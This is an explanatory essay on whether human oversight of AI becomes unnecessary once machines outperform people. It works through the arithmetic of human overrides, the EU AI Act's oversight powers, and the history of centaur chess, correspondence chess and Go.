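# Whether human oversight of AI becomes unnecessary once machines outperform humans in a domain

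## What human oversight is, and when a weaker checker can help

Human oversight of an AI system is any arrangement that lets people check, correct, stop or redirect it. A radiologist who reviews each scan after a program has read it exercises oversight, and so does the hospital board that can cancel the program's license. The usual argument for human oversight depends on the person being better at the work than the machine, or at least good enough to notice its mistakes. This is no longer true in chess, and it seems doubtful in several other fields. Some technologists conclude that human checking is temporary.

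### The claim and its proponents

The precedent comes from chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For some years afterward, the strongest player was a centaur, a team in which a machine suggested moves and a human made the final choice. Today the human partner seems to add nothing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied this pattern to programming in an interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times in February 2026. Infobae's *La “fase centauro”* (2026) reports that Amodei said software was already in its centaur phase, thought demand for engineers might even rise while the phase lasts, and warned that it could be very brief. It also reports that he expected the disruption to spread soon to law, consulting, finance and medicine.

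In Infobae's account, the machine first does part of the work under a person's supervision, then does all of it under supervision, and then the supervision becomes unnecessary. This took fifteen or twenty years in chess, and Amodei reckons it might take a few in programming. But the final step is Infobae's wording, not a quotation from Amodei, and it goes much further than the others. A human partner can stop improving the work long before it is safe to leave the work unsupervised, and the history of chess is evidence only about when the partner stops helping.

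The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, draws a similar lesson from chess but limits it to what he calls fact-based tasks, such as judging whether a tumor is cancerous. For many applications, he expects a period in which humans and AI work best together, but on fact-based tasks the best AI will probably go on to outperform both humans alone and human-AI teams. He expects people to keep decisions that depend on a society's values, such as choosing the right immigration policy. Once people have set the rules, machines might apply them and refer hard cases back to people.

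Both men also talk about jobs, which is a separate question from oversight. In May 2026, Amodei suggested that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent may expand until it fills people's working time, as Lichtenberg reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026). Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, so the adjustment may not go smoothly. Even if a profession stayed fully employed, it could still check less and less of what its machines produce.

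Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, disputes the idea that automating tasks leaves humans with no role. Commenting on a chart in which Anthropic tracked how much of its own research its models carry out, he predicted that AI can take over any task people understand well enough to specify, while people keep the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalize. In his view, people don't have to be involved in every task, provided that the whole process keeps enough points at which they can exercise oversight. He worries that those points could disappear in a closed loop of AI systems improving AI systems.

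### Three levels of oversight

People disagree partly because they mean different things by human oversight. In the narrowest form, output review, a person checks each output before it takes effect, as when an editor approves every article that a program drafts. In a looser form, the machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. In the widest form, system-level oversight, people set the system's goals, test it, watch its overall results and can withdraw it, without looking at each output.

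Output review can be told apart from monitoring by what happens if the person does nothing, since the machine's action goes through under monitoring but not under output review. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) trace the vocabulary for this distinction to military, aviation and vehicle systems, where writers speak of a human "on the loop" who could intervene but need not. They also complain that "human in the loop" has become so vague that it conveys almost nothing about what the person sees, when the person can act, or whether acting has any effect. Citing the researcher Ben Green, they argue that a rule requiring some unspecified human involvement can give agencies cover for adopting a flawed algorithm, which means that oversight of that sort may be worse than none.

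The European Union's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists two separate powers for the people who oversee a high-risk system. They can disregard, override or reverse an output in a particular situation, and they can intervene in the system's operation or halt it with a stop button or something similar. An override here is a human decision that replaces the machine's. Someone who is bad at overrides can still be capable of stopping the system when its results are visibly wrong.

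Neither power settles whether an organization should be using the system at all. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), a forum of data protection authorities, stated in a resolution that human oversight will not adequately remedy a system that is badly designed, misapplied or fundamentally flawed. It said organizations must first determine whether an AI system is appropriate in the context and whether the one they chose will be effective there. These decisions concern the whole system, so a reviewer of individual cases cannot make up for an organization's failure to make them.

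The chess argument therefore applies most directly to output review. An engine (a program that plays a board game) needs no help choosing its moves, but people decided that it should play chess and can still switch it off.

### What "outperforms" can mean

"Outperform humans" can mean that a machine is better than people on average, better than the best person, or better in every single case. These meanings have very different implications for human oversight.

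Whether a machine outperforms humans on average depends on which humans it is compared with. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with people recruited online. The 952 test questions ranged from specialist science to detecting deception. The model got 68.9 percent right, compared with 49.9 percent for the human majority vote. That is a large lead over paid raters without special training, but it is weak evidence about how the model compares with specialists. Chess engines pass a much harder test because they can beat the world champion.

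Even when a model has a large lead over humans, they can still be right where it is wrong. In the same experiment, this was true of the human majority on 8.9 percent of all questions, or about one in eleven. For the model to be better in every case, that figure would have to be zero, and only then would it follow directly that a human override can never help.

An average can also hide which errors a machine makes. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 patients are ill. A doctor detects 9 of the 10 and correctly clears 900 of the 990 healthy patients, for a total of 909 right answers. A machine detects only 6 of the ill patients but clears 970 of the healthy ones, for a total of 976. The machine is more accurate overall but misses four times as many ill patients. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) formally distinguish being more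 accurate overall from a stronger condition, taken from the psychologist Paul Meehl, of being better both at detecting the illness and at ruling it out.

Meehl also gave the exceptions their standard name, "broken leg" cases. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema on a given evening, but anyone who knows he broke his leg that morning can predict better. In such cases a person is right to depart from a generally better machine, usually because the machine lacked some relevant fact.

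### The override rule

How much such departures are worth is a matter of simple arithmetic. Suppose a person sees every case and overrides the machine in a share r of them. In the rest, the team's answer is the machine's answer, so nothing changes. Write h for the human's accuracy on the overridden cases and m for the machine's accuracy on those same cases. Then:

gain in accuracy = r × (h − m)

If a question has two possible answers and exactly one is right, overriding the machine means choosing the other answer. So h = 1 − m, and the gain becomes r × (1 − 2m), which is positive only when m is below one half. Overriding therefore helps if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases the person overrides. It makes no difference if the machine is wrong in exactly half of them, and does harm if it is wrong in fewer.

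Suppose a machine is right in 90 of 100 cases and a person overrides it in 10. If the machine was right in 4 of those 10, the person makes 4 correct answers wrong and corrects 6 errors, so together they get 92 cases right. If the machine was right in 8, the person makes 8 correct answers wrong and corrects only 2 errors, so the total falls to 84.

The formula doesn't include the person's accuracy over all 100 cases, so someone who would get only 70 right alone could still bring the team to 92. But that person disagrees with the machine in at least 20 cases, and the machine is right in most of them. If the person overrode the machine at every disagreement, the team would get only 70 right. A weaker checker helps only by choosing the right cases to override, which means accepting the machine's answer in most disagreements.

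The more accurate a machine is, the harder it is to choose when to override it. If it makes 5 errors in 100 cases, a person who overrides it 10 times will at best correct all 5 and spoil 5 right answers, for no net gain. Anyone who overrides more often than twice the machine's error rate is certain to lower the score. If the machine errs once in 100 cases, even three overrides are too many.

Campagner and colleagues prove a version of the rule for cases where the machine is more accurate than the human and the final decision differs from the machine's only where the human disagreed. With two possible answers, the team is more accurate than either member alone if and only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases where the human overrides it. When there are more than two possible answers, this condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient, because the human may replace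 one wrong answer with another.

Their reanalysis of seven clinical studies illustrates how demanding this is. In one study, radiologists read knee scans with advice from a simulated AI system that was right 80 percent of the time. They overrode the system 440 times. It was wrong in 202 of those cases (46 percent) and right in 238 (54 percent). The radiologists were not far short of the threshold, but their final decisions were only 77 percent correct, worse than the system alone. In all four studies where the machine was more accurate than the clinicians, the clinicians' overrides failed the test. In the other three, where the clinicians were slightly more accurate to start with, the team was more accurate than either alone. All four failures involved simulated systems, so it is uncertain how far this carries over to real products.

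If the machine's confidence is a good guide to its errors, a program can send people only the doubtful cases, so they need not find them unaided. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that this worked in a fact-checking experiment. The AI alone was 87.7 percent accurate, better than the human raters overall. Passing its low-confidence cases to people raised accuracy to 89.3 percent, and also showing them the evidence the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict, raised it to 91.3 percent. On those cases the people were more accurate than the AI assistant, so h exceeded m.

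The method needs a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the model was about as confident when wrong as when right, and routing by confidence gained only 0.4 percentage points. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were each right 66 percent of the time and found that those whose confidence better tracked their errors brought larger joint gains. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on eight datasets and found that combining human and AI answers added little, on average, over the better of the two. A weaker checker can therefore help in some settings, but not reliably.

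Theory also gives a reason to expect a centaur phase to end in some tasks. In the model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a team can outperform both of its members only if the improving AI becomes good enough to help the human before it becomes good enough to replace them. The range of AI skill between those two points is narrower when the human's information overlaps more with the AI's. The range ends because people misuse the AI's advice, and past some level of AI skill this misuse lowers the team's performance more than the human's own knowledge raises it. The model does not settle how long the phase lasts in any given field, or whether people in some fields will continue to have facts that the AI lacks.

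### Features of the task

Five features of a task bear on whether a human check can satisfy the rule, and on whether anyone could tell.

One is a clear objective, a goal such as checkmate that is stated so exactly that any result can be scored without dispute. Without one, there is no agreed ground truth (the correct answer against which to score human and machine), so h and m have no settled values. Schneier's division between facts and values roughly matches the division between tasks with and without a clear objective, though a single task can involve both facts and values. A reader who commented under Schneier's essay gave the example of self-driving cars. They may turn out to kill fewer people than human drivers do, but a society could still find the deaths they cause less acceptable. Goals that people cannot state in full, or do not agree on, are weakly specified objectives, and they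 raise problems beyond accuracy.

A checkable outcome is a result whose correctness people can establish reliably and with reasonable effort, whoever produced it. Even a clear objective can lack a checkable outcome. For example, the question "Will this dam survive a once-in-500-years flood?" has a definite answer, but nobody will learn it soon. When outcomes can't be checked, a reviewer may override a machine's decisions for years without finding out whether the overrides help.

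Cheap, repeatable trials help both the machine and its checker. A game-playing program can improve by playing millions of games against itself, a method called self-play, and its makers can measure its error rate on each kind of position. Trials of a new surgical technique are slow and cost far more.

A weaker checker's usefulness also depends on whether the task's rules fix in advance everything that can happen, as they do in chess. In a hospital or a courtroom, facts turn up that no designer anticipated, and a person on the spot may be the only one who knows them.

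Accuracy counts every mistake as equal, so the rule for when to override the machine changes when some mistakes do more harm than others. If missing a machine error does harm C and a needless override does harm c, overriding is worthwhile whenever the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds c / (C + c). This threshold is one half when the two harms are equal, but one tenth if a missed tumor is nine times as bad as an unnecessary second scan. The person in the earlier example overrode the machine ten times and was right only twice, which lowered accuracy by 6 points. If the machine had given the all-clear in all ten cases, and an unnecessary scan counts as one unit of harm, the two correct overrides prevented 18 units and the eight false alarms caused 8, so the patients as a group were better off.

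The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, takes a compatible position from a legal perspective. Its checklist (EDPS, 2026) calls for oversight in proportion to risk, with more formal and fail-safe arrangements where a decision threatens people's rights and lighter ones where little is at stake, as in a game of chess.

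## Chess, from human champions to engines playing alone

Chess has almost every feature that favors a machine over the person checking it, including a clear objective, fixed rules and trials that take few resources. If human help loses its value in any domain, it should do so in chess. As far as anyone can tell, it has, but the evidence for when this happened is weaker than people who cite chess as a precedent usually assume.

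### How an engine chooses a move

An engine looks ahead through possible moves and uses an evaluation function to score the positions it reaches. The scores are in pawns, so +1.00 means White's advantage is worth about one extra pawn, and 0.00 means neither side is ahead.

Suppose White can play move A or move B. The engine examines Black's two replies to B and scores the resulting positions +0.5 and +0.2 for White. Black will pick the reply that is worse for White, so B is worth +0.2. The engine then turns to A and finds that Black's first reply leaves White at −1.0. A can't be worth more than that, so it is worse than B, and the engine drops it without examining Black's other replies. Real engines repeat this many moves deep. Skipping branches, which programmers call pruning, lets them look much further ahead.

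Engines also skip branches that merely look bad, and every search stops at some depth. If a line of play loses a knight on the tenth move and wins the game on the twelfth, an engine that stops at the tenth will score it as a failure. Much of what people later contributed to their engines was getting around this weakness.

According to *When machines take over*, a study of professional chess by the sociologist Anicker (2025), a grandmaster (a holder of the game's highest title) may calculate 100 positions on a turn and a machine more than 10 million. For decades, strong players told programmers what makes a position good, and the programmers wrote rules to match. But players couldn't put everything they knew into words, so engines judged quiet positions worse than people did, even though they calculated far better. Neural networks closed that gap in judgment. AlphaZero learned chess in 2017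 only by playing itself. In 2019 Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on the same design, overtook the best conventional engine while calculating about a thousandth as many moves per minute.

### Elo ratings and the years when machines passed people

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating. A rating rises when its holder does better than expected and falls when the holder does worse, and only the difference between two ratings means anything. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half, a player who is d points ahead can expect this score per game:

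expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Anicker reports a rating of 3642 for Stockfish, the strongest engine in April 2025, and 2882 for Magnus Carlsen at his peak, the highest any human has reached. That lead of 760 points implies an expected score of almost 0.99 for Stockfish. This is only an estimate, because Stockfish earned its rating against other engines and Carlsen earned his against people, but Stockfish is clearly stronger.

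Machines took about half a century to surpass the best human chess players. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a 1957 program rated roughly 800, a beginner's level, though it describes its sources for the early ratings as weak. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master (one rank below grandmaster), bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet, then lost 4–0 to the machine Deep Thought in 1989. Kasparov won both his games against Deep Thought that year. He beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, then lost to an improved version 3½–2½ in May 1997.

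Deep Blue won by only one point over six games, and AI Impacts notes that this didn't show it was the stronger player overall. Other results from the time suggest that people and machines were closely matched. At the 1997 Aegon tournament in The Hague, 50 people played against 50 programs, and the programs won by 151½ points to 148½. Three matches in 2002 and 2003 between leading players and programs running on commercially available computers ended in ties.

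Chess programs clearly beat human players in 2005 and again in 2006, when the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost to a program running on a desktop computer. His match was the last major one between a human and a machine. AI Impacts also dates the point when engines overtook humans to 2006, when the engine Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list while the best human, Kasparov, was rated 2851. By July 2020, the top engine on that list had reached 3558.

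For nearly a decade after Deep Blue, the best people and the best machines were about equally strong overall but good at different things, so it isn't surprising that they made a good team.

### The centaur period

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov accused IBM of letting a human player help the machine, but he never proved it. Anicker observes that the accusation was plausible only because a strong player's intuition could still have improved Deep Blue's moves.

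The next year Kasparov turned the same idea into a format called advanced chess. In June 1998, he and Veselin Topalov played a six-game match in León, Spain, and drew 3–3. Each player had an hour per game and could consult the engine Fritz 5. The León events continued until 2002. Viswanathan Anand won three in a row before losing to Kramnik.

Freestyle chess opened the format to everyone. Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online tournaments, known as PAL/CSS, with 132,000 euros in total prizes. Entrants could play alone, let a program play, or combine the two however they liked. Two American amateurs who knew chess software very well, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first tournament under the name ZackS, although many people had expected the grandmasters to dominate.

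Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, write that a centaur, a human playing with the help of engines, won all eight tournaments, although engines were by then stronger than any unaided human. The second tournament is hard to classify because the winner, Zorchamp, relied on Hydra, a powerful chess machine from the United Arab Emirates, and it is unclear how much a person added. Shoresh and Loewenstein also cite an analysis by Sebastian Krakowski and colleagues, who found no relation between how people did in ordinary tournaments and how the same people did as centaurs. Skill at chess apparently mattered less than skill at running engines, which fits with amateurs having won one of the tournaments.

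### What the human contributed, and how it lost its value

Centaurs often ran several engines at once. The human had little to decide unless the engines disagreed, and then chose which one to follow. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, describes this choice as the human's main job, more important than the human's own chess judgment. This was a sensible way to decide when to override an engine. If two engines recommend different moves, at least one may be wrong, so the human was intervening where the engines' error rate was higher than usual.

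According to Marginal Revolution, the human job of choosing among engines disappeared when engines became so strong that choosing no longer helped. Engines have since become more varied, so the choice matters again, but a program now makes it. Tom Zahavy and colleagues combined up to ten systems based on AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy, and the combination switches to another when one gets stuck. It played better than AlphaZero alone and did better on a kind of puzzle that a program trained to win ordinary games may misjudge.

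People also guided engines' searches. The best account of this comes from Jon Edwards, an American who won the world championship in correspondence chess, in which players take days over each move and may use engines. *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) gives the most detail on his 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12, Edwards, playing White, made a bishop move that engines and strong players had dismissed because it appears to lose a knight three moves later. White then has a bishop sacrifice that wins by force.

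An engine that started its search from the position before the sacrifice rejected the move for days. The player had written a book about that type of sacrifice, so he had reason to try it. When he entered the move by hand and the engine searched from there, it confirmed that White was winning. He had prepared the move before the game, using the engine to test an idea it hadn't found.

The remaining human contribution was long-term planning. Edwards argues that engines are weakest when the pawns are locked together and neither side can force a change in the position, so a plan may take dozens of moves to show any effect. The engine then scores every sensible move at about 0.00, which makes its first choice close to arbitrary. A person who knows how grandmasters have handled that pawn structure can choose among the equally scored moves with a plan in mind.

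If several moves all lead to a draw against perfect defense, overriding one in favor of another can make the opponent's task harder, but it doesn't correct an error. It wins games only while opponents still make mistakes.

*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards's second account of the same years, is much gloomier. He writes that everything changed with neural-network engines. His two examples of winning ideas beyond the engines' reach come from what he calls the pre-neural days. His third example is a game from the world final that began in 2020, in which he wanted to force one of Black's pawns forward until Black's position collapsed. Getting it part of the way took 37 moves. He believed he could force the next advance, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which allows a draw under the rules. He tried another route, but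 the game was drawn.

The newest example of a human plan beyond the engines' horizon ended in a draw, like most of the other games in that final. The player also chose which of his own games to present as evidence. They show convincingly that engines of 2017 missed things a well-prepared person could find. They can't show how often people sent their engines in the wrong direction, because players seldom publish the games where that happened.

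Players once gained an edge by researching openings more thoroughly than their opponents, but now both sides can look up much of the same research. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* lists online databases that give an engine evaluation of every opening move, as well as tables that hold the exact result of every position with seven or fewer pieces.

### Testing when the human stopped helping

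In the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, computer scientist Kenneth Regan tried to measure the quality of centaur play directly. He had the engine Stockfish 4, released in August 2013, analyze games to a fixed depth of 19 and compared its evaluations with the moves played. Each of his 4,374 data points covers at least 100 moves. Of these data points, 850 come from the PAL/CSS tournaments and most of the rest come from computer tournaments and matches.

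He measured how often a player chose the same move as Stockfish, and the player's average error per move, meaning how much worse Stockfish scored the chosen move than its own. His third measure adjusted that error for how lopsided the position was, since players make larger errors when they are already well ahead or behind.

His main comparison was between the 850 freestyle performances and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. If the two groups did not differ, about half of the top 100 would be freestyle performances. Ranked by matching moves, freestyle performances took 85 of the top 100 places and 8 of the top 10. Ranked by either measure of error, they took slightly less than half of the places.

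The error figures are probably the better guide, because a team that consults several engines will tend to choose moves that many engines favor, and so will often match Stockfish whether or not those moves are the best. But two features of the data bias the error figures against the centaurs. The best-performing engines each had 120 minutes for their first 40 moves, while freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus a few seconds per move. Freestyle was also open to all, so the 850 performances include weak teams and some programs playing alone.

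Regan also cautions that his analyzing engine used less time per move than the players had. He repeated the study with Stockfish because an earlier version relied on Rybka, the engine many of the teams had used themselves. The University at Buffalo comparison supports the modest conclusion that, up to 2008, freestyle play as a whole was about as accurate as that of engines with generous thinking time, and perhaps better in some ways. It doesn't cover centaurs with later engines, because the tournaments had ended.

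The closest thing to a later test is the Ultimate Challenge, an online freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, held in April and May 2017. The engine Zor finished first, and the best centaur, Thomas A. Anderson, came third. The result fits the view that the centaur is finished, though the margin was tiny. Late in the event, a participant called Ozymandias recalculated the standings in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, giving Zor 11½ points from 20 games and the best three centaurs 11 each.

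About 89 percent of the games were draws. At that rate, luck alone would typically move a player's total by about three quarters of a point over 20 games, so a half-point lead is too small to show which player was stronger. Ozymandias adds that Zor had easier opponents than its rivals, and that one of them played a losing line that another player had lost with four rounds earlier.

The labels were also unreliable, as Ozymandias found eight cases in which the official files recorded a centaur as an engine or the reverse. On his corrected list, centaurs scored 209½ points from 425 games, or 49.3 percent. That score shows no advantage for the humans, but the tournament paired players with similar scores, which keeps everyone near 50 percent. The results are good evidence that centaurs had lost the clear lead they held ten years earlier, but not that including a human made the team weaker.

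### Correspondence chess, where engines are legal

Correspondence chess has always allowed human help, so it provides results for the years in which freestyle chess has none. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) permits engines, and all top players use them. The federation's 32nd final, which Edwards won, ran from June 2020 to October 2022, and players had 50 days for every ten moves.

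Seventeen players played each other once, and press and forum reports say that 119 of the 136 games (87.5 percent) were drawn. The full table of results that Edwards prints confirms this. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. The other 16 players drew 116 of the 120 games they played against each other.

Even the few wins are weak evidence of chess skill. A contributor to *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a discussion on the US Chess forum, ran some of the last-placed player's losses through Stockfish and found that the final positions were even, so something other than the play probably decided those games. Four players tied for first with 9 points and two wins each, and Edwards beat the other three on a tie-break, 68.25 to 68. He says one of his two wins followed a clerical error.

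Winners of earlier finals won more games. The winner of ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* scored 11 points from 16 games, with six wins, while 9½ points and three wins were enough to win its *World Championship 29 Final*.

The draws have continued, and the federation has started changing the game in response. In November 2025, correspondence players discussed a new ICCF event for players rated around 2500 in a thread started by Uski (2025), *ICCF tries to value draws*. The organizers prescribe the openings, as engine championships do, so that games begin from unbalanced positions. Jef Kaan wrote in the thread that otherwise every game would be a draw. Harvey Williamson, who was playing in the event, was glad that the tournament wouldn't consist almost entirely of draws.

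The draws alone can't show that the human partner now adds nothing. Strong players have long suspected that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) quotes the first world champion, Wilhelm Steinitz, saying that experts already agreed on this in his day. In Steinitz's 1886 title match, 75 percent of the games had a winner, compared with under 25 percent of the slow games in Carlsen's five title matches, mainly because modern players make far fewer mistakes. If both sides play well enough to hold the draw, further improvement on one side, including any from a human partner, doesn't change the result.

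Correspondence finals also don't test centaurs against engines playing alone, because every finalist is a centaur. A proper test would use the same engine and hardware on both sides, with a person directing one side, over hundreds of games from prescribed, unbalanced openings. These openings would make the test practical because they allow decisive results.

Edwards insists that the person still matters. He calls it a fantasy that someone could draw with correspondence grandmasters by running Stockfish on a laptop, and challenges anyone who believes it to prove it. But he also reports that Russian players, cut off from powerful computers by sanctions, finished near the bottom of the Correspondence Chess Olympiad, and he attributes this to their hardware. He runs two servers that can together evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second. If a team of experienced players drops out of the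 lead group because it lost its hardware, then results depend heavily on hardware, whatever the player adds.

A player can always copy the engine's move, so they can help or harm only by choosing a different one. With current engines, choosing a different move no longer seems to improve results.

### How long the centaur period lasted

Estimates of how long centaurs, or teams of humans and engines, had an edge in chess range from about ten to twenty years. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reposts a comment in which the essayist Gwern Branwen wrote that the centaur era had lasted "barely a decade". Infobae reported that Amodei put it at fifteen to twenty years. As early as 2013, Cowen and others thought centaurs had hardly any advantage left. But in May 2017, the month the engine Zor won its tournament, Kasparov told Cowen in an interview that a centaur with the right operator could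 still beat the best machines.

They disagree partly because they measure different periods. One runs ten years, from León in 1998 to the last PAL/CSS tournament in 2008. Anicker uses the twenty years from Deep Blue to AlphaZero, and holds that by 2017 human intervention could only make an engine play worse. His own material suggests that the change was gradual. In commentary on the 2024 world championship, a former challenger for the title recalled that ten years earlier he would happily have taken on a supercomputer with his knowledge and a normal laptop. He said he was now unsure whether he and a supercomputer together would be more useful than the supercomputer alone.

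The large tournaments ended in 2008, so nobody was measuring the human contribution during the years that matter most. Gwern thought the era would have looked shorter if the tournaments had continued, or if IBM had kept up serious research after Deep Blue. The safest statement is that the human helped in 2005, still helped the best-prepared correspondence players in 2017, and has shown no measurable benefit since neural-network engines became standard. This is compatible with Amodei's range, but the range depends partly on which endpoints he chose, so it is a shaky basis for predicting how long the same phase will last in programming.

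Gwern drew a more general lesson. He argued that the outcome in chess should have been obvious in advance, because nothing prevented engines from improving, and that advocates of human-machine teams had encouraged complacency about jobs. A reader replied that games with complete information and a limited set of moves are a poor guide to the rest of human work. Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov had generalized from those same games while the results suited them. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't answer the reader's objection, which counts equally against optimistic and pessimistic lessons from chess.

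### How a weaker partner could still improve a stronger engine

Centaurs, teams of a human and an engine, may have lost their advantage over engines alone because people no longer know anything about chess that engines don't, or because people occasionally do but can't tell when. Shoresh and Loewenstein separated these possibilities with a simulation in which one program stood in for the human.

The stand-in was Maia, a neural network trained only on human games to predict human moves. It played at a rating of about 1900, the level of a strong club player. Its partner was Leela, trained only by self-play. Each proposed a move without looking ahead, and when the proposals differed, a third program, the manager, picked one. The team played 1,000 games against Stockfish from 500 starting positions, playing each position once with each color. The score is the share of points won.

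In the first experiment the partners were about equally strong. Maia alone scored 0.40 against a weakened Stockfish and Leela alone scored 0.35. The results with different managers were:

| Who chose between the two moves | Team's score |
|---|---|
| A strong engine with a one-move search | 0.48 |
| The same engine with its best search setting | 0.50 |
| A network trained on which partner's choices led to wins | 0.54 |
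| An "oracle" that simulated how each choice would turn out | 0.80 |

The strong engine at its deepest search would have scored 0.94 playing the games itself, but as a manager it did barely better than at its weakest setting. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it judged each move as though an expert would play the rest of the game, when the weaker partners had to. The trained network never saw the proposed moves. It learned which kinds of position suited which partner, and this helped more than superior chess knowledge. It also learned some basic chess, such as paying more attention to pieces under attack, so the skill of running a team probably isn't entirely separate from knowing the subject.

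They then kept Maia fixed and replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions, strengthening the opponent to match. At the smallest gap in strength between the partners, the engine manager and the trained network each still produced a team better than Leela alone, but neither did at the two larger gaps. The oracle still produced large gains at the widest gap. It chose the weaker partner's move in only a few positions, where the choice mattered a great deal.

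This is the override rule applied to a long game. The weaker player can still contribute, but the valuable cases become so rare that no information available during a real game is enough to identify them. The oracle knew in advance how the opponent would reply, so some of its gains may come from exploiting that particular opponent rather than from better chess. The simulation also involved no people, and its simulated manager could not test ideas, restart a search or compare engines, as real centaurs could. The simulation is a plausible explanation of why the centaur period ended, and it gives little reason to expect that more effort from human partners would bring the period back.

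### What people still do

People who organize chess no longer supply moves to engines, but they still do nearly everything else. In effect, they oversee the system without reviewing the engines' moves.

Even a championship between engines depends on human decisions. The 2017 rules in *Chess.com Announces Computer Chess Championship* fixed the number of processor threads and the memory each engine got, banned opening books, and required engines to play endings out to mate or a forced draw for viewers. Each engine played every other twice, once with each color. People also test new versions of engines in long matches before trusting them, which is easy because a version that wins more games is better. When nearly all correspondence games became draws, ICCF members discussed a new tie-break at their 2023 congress, and the federation later tried out prescribed openings. An engine could have calculated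 the effect of either change, but it was up to the players to decide whether correspondence chess needed more decisive games.

People also police cheating, and strong engines have made that job bigger. Organizers of ordinary tournaments forbid engine help, but a phone can now run an engine that beats any player in the world. Investigators use statistics such as Regan's matching rates to check whether a player's moves resemble an engine's too closely, but people decide what counts as proof and what the penalty should be.

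People now rely entirely on engines to judge which chess moves are good. Anicker studied about 271 hours of commentary from 11 leading tournaments between 2013 and 2024, along with forums and interviews. In 2013, commentators on the world championship worked without engines to give viewers a human perspective, but anyone watching with an engine at home could see their mistakes. From 2014, broadcasters compromised by showing a bar beside the board that indicates which side is ahead according to the engine, without revealing the best move. Commentators now adjust their opinions when the bar moves, and professionals measure the accuracy of a game by how closely it follows the engine's choices.

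Yet the audience has grown, along with prize money and the number of tournaments. Spectators want to see people struggle, take risks and make mistakes, and the evaluation bar lets casual viewers notice a blunder the moment it happens. Organizers have responded with faster games, in which players make more mistakes, and some broadcasts show the players' heart rates.

Anicker warns against expecting an equally good outcome in other professions. People value human participation in chess for its own sake, but few patients would accept a less accurate reading of their scan so that a radiologist could stay involved. He also points out that machine superiority in chess is beyond dispute because anyone who doubts it can test it by playing an engine. In journalism or software development, where skill is harder to measure, he expects people to keep their authority longer, partly by redefining the work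 around what they still do best.

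## Go and other games

If what happened in chess happens wherever machines outperform people, it should at least happen in other games. Machines have overtaken the best human players in most popular games. But Go provides the best evidence that an engine can be far stronger than any person and still make errors that an amateur can see.

### When machines overtook people

| Game | When machines overtook the best people | Main method | Centaur period |
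|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Mid-1990s | Search with a scoring function, then a proof in 2007 | Unknown |
| Backgammon | 1990s | Self-play and simulated games | Unknown |
| Othello | 1997 | Search with a scoring function | Unknown |
| Chess | Between 1997 and 2006 | Search with a scoring function, later neural networks | Yes, from 1998, length disputed |
| Go | 2016 to 2017 | Neural networks, self-play and search | Unknown, but short if there was one |
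| Poker (two players, no betting limit) | 2017 | Self-play that minimizes regret | Unknown |
| StarCraft II | Unclear, top league in 2019 | Human games, then self-play among many versions | Unknown |

Some of these dates are rough. The checkers program Chinook lost to the champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1992, and IEEE Spectrum's *checkers solved* (2007) reports that he had to withdraw from the rematch in 1994. Chinook therefore never beat him in a match, although Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* says it was clearly ahead of human players more than a decade before 2007. In StarCraft II, a real-time war game, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league, Grandmaster, in 2019. That put it among the best players, but not necessarily above all of them.

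"Unknown" in the last column leaves open whether mixed teams ever had an edge, but in Go there was little time for one. Programs played at amateur level until AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. It beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016, and by January 2017 a later version had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The best people and the best machines were evenly matched for about fifteen months at most, compared with nearly a decade in chess. A profession in which machines improve as abruptly as they did in Go might have hardly any centaur phase.

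### Solved games

In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that they had solved the game and that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Checkers has about 500 billion billion possible positions, and dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989.

Such a proof doesn't have to cover every position. To show that Black can always draw, a computer must consider every move White might make but only one good reply to each. It calculates the exact results of simple endings, then searches forward from the start until every line reaches an ending with a known result. A matching search shows that White can always draw too. The University of Alberta (2007) said the proof required solving 19 of the three-move openings and that it would solve the rest later.

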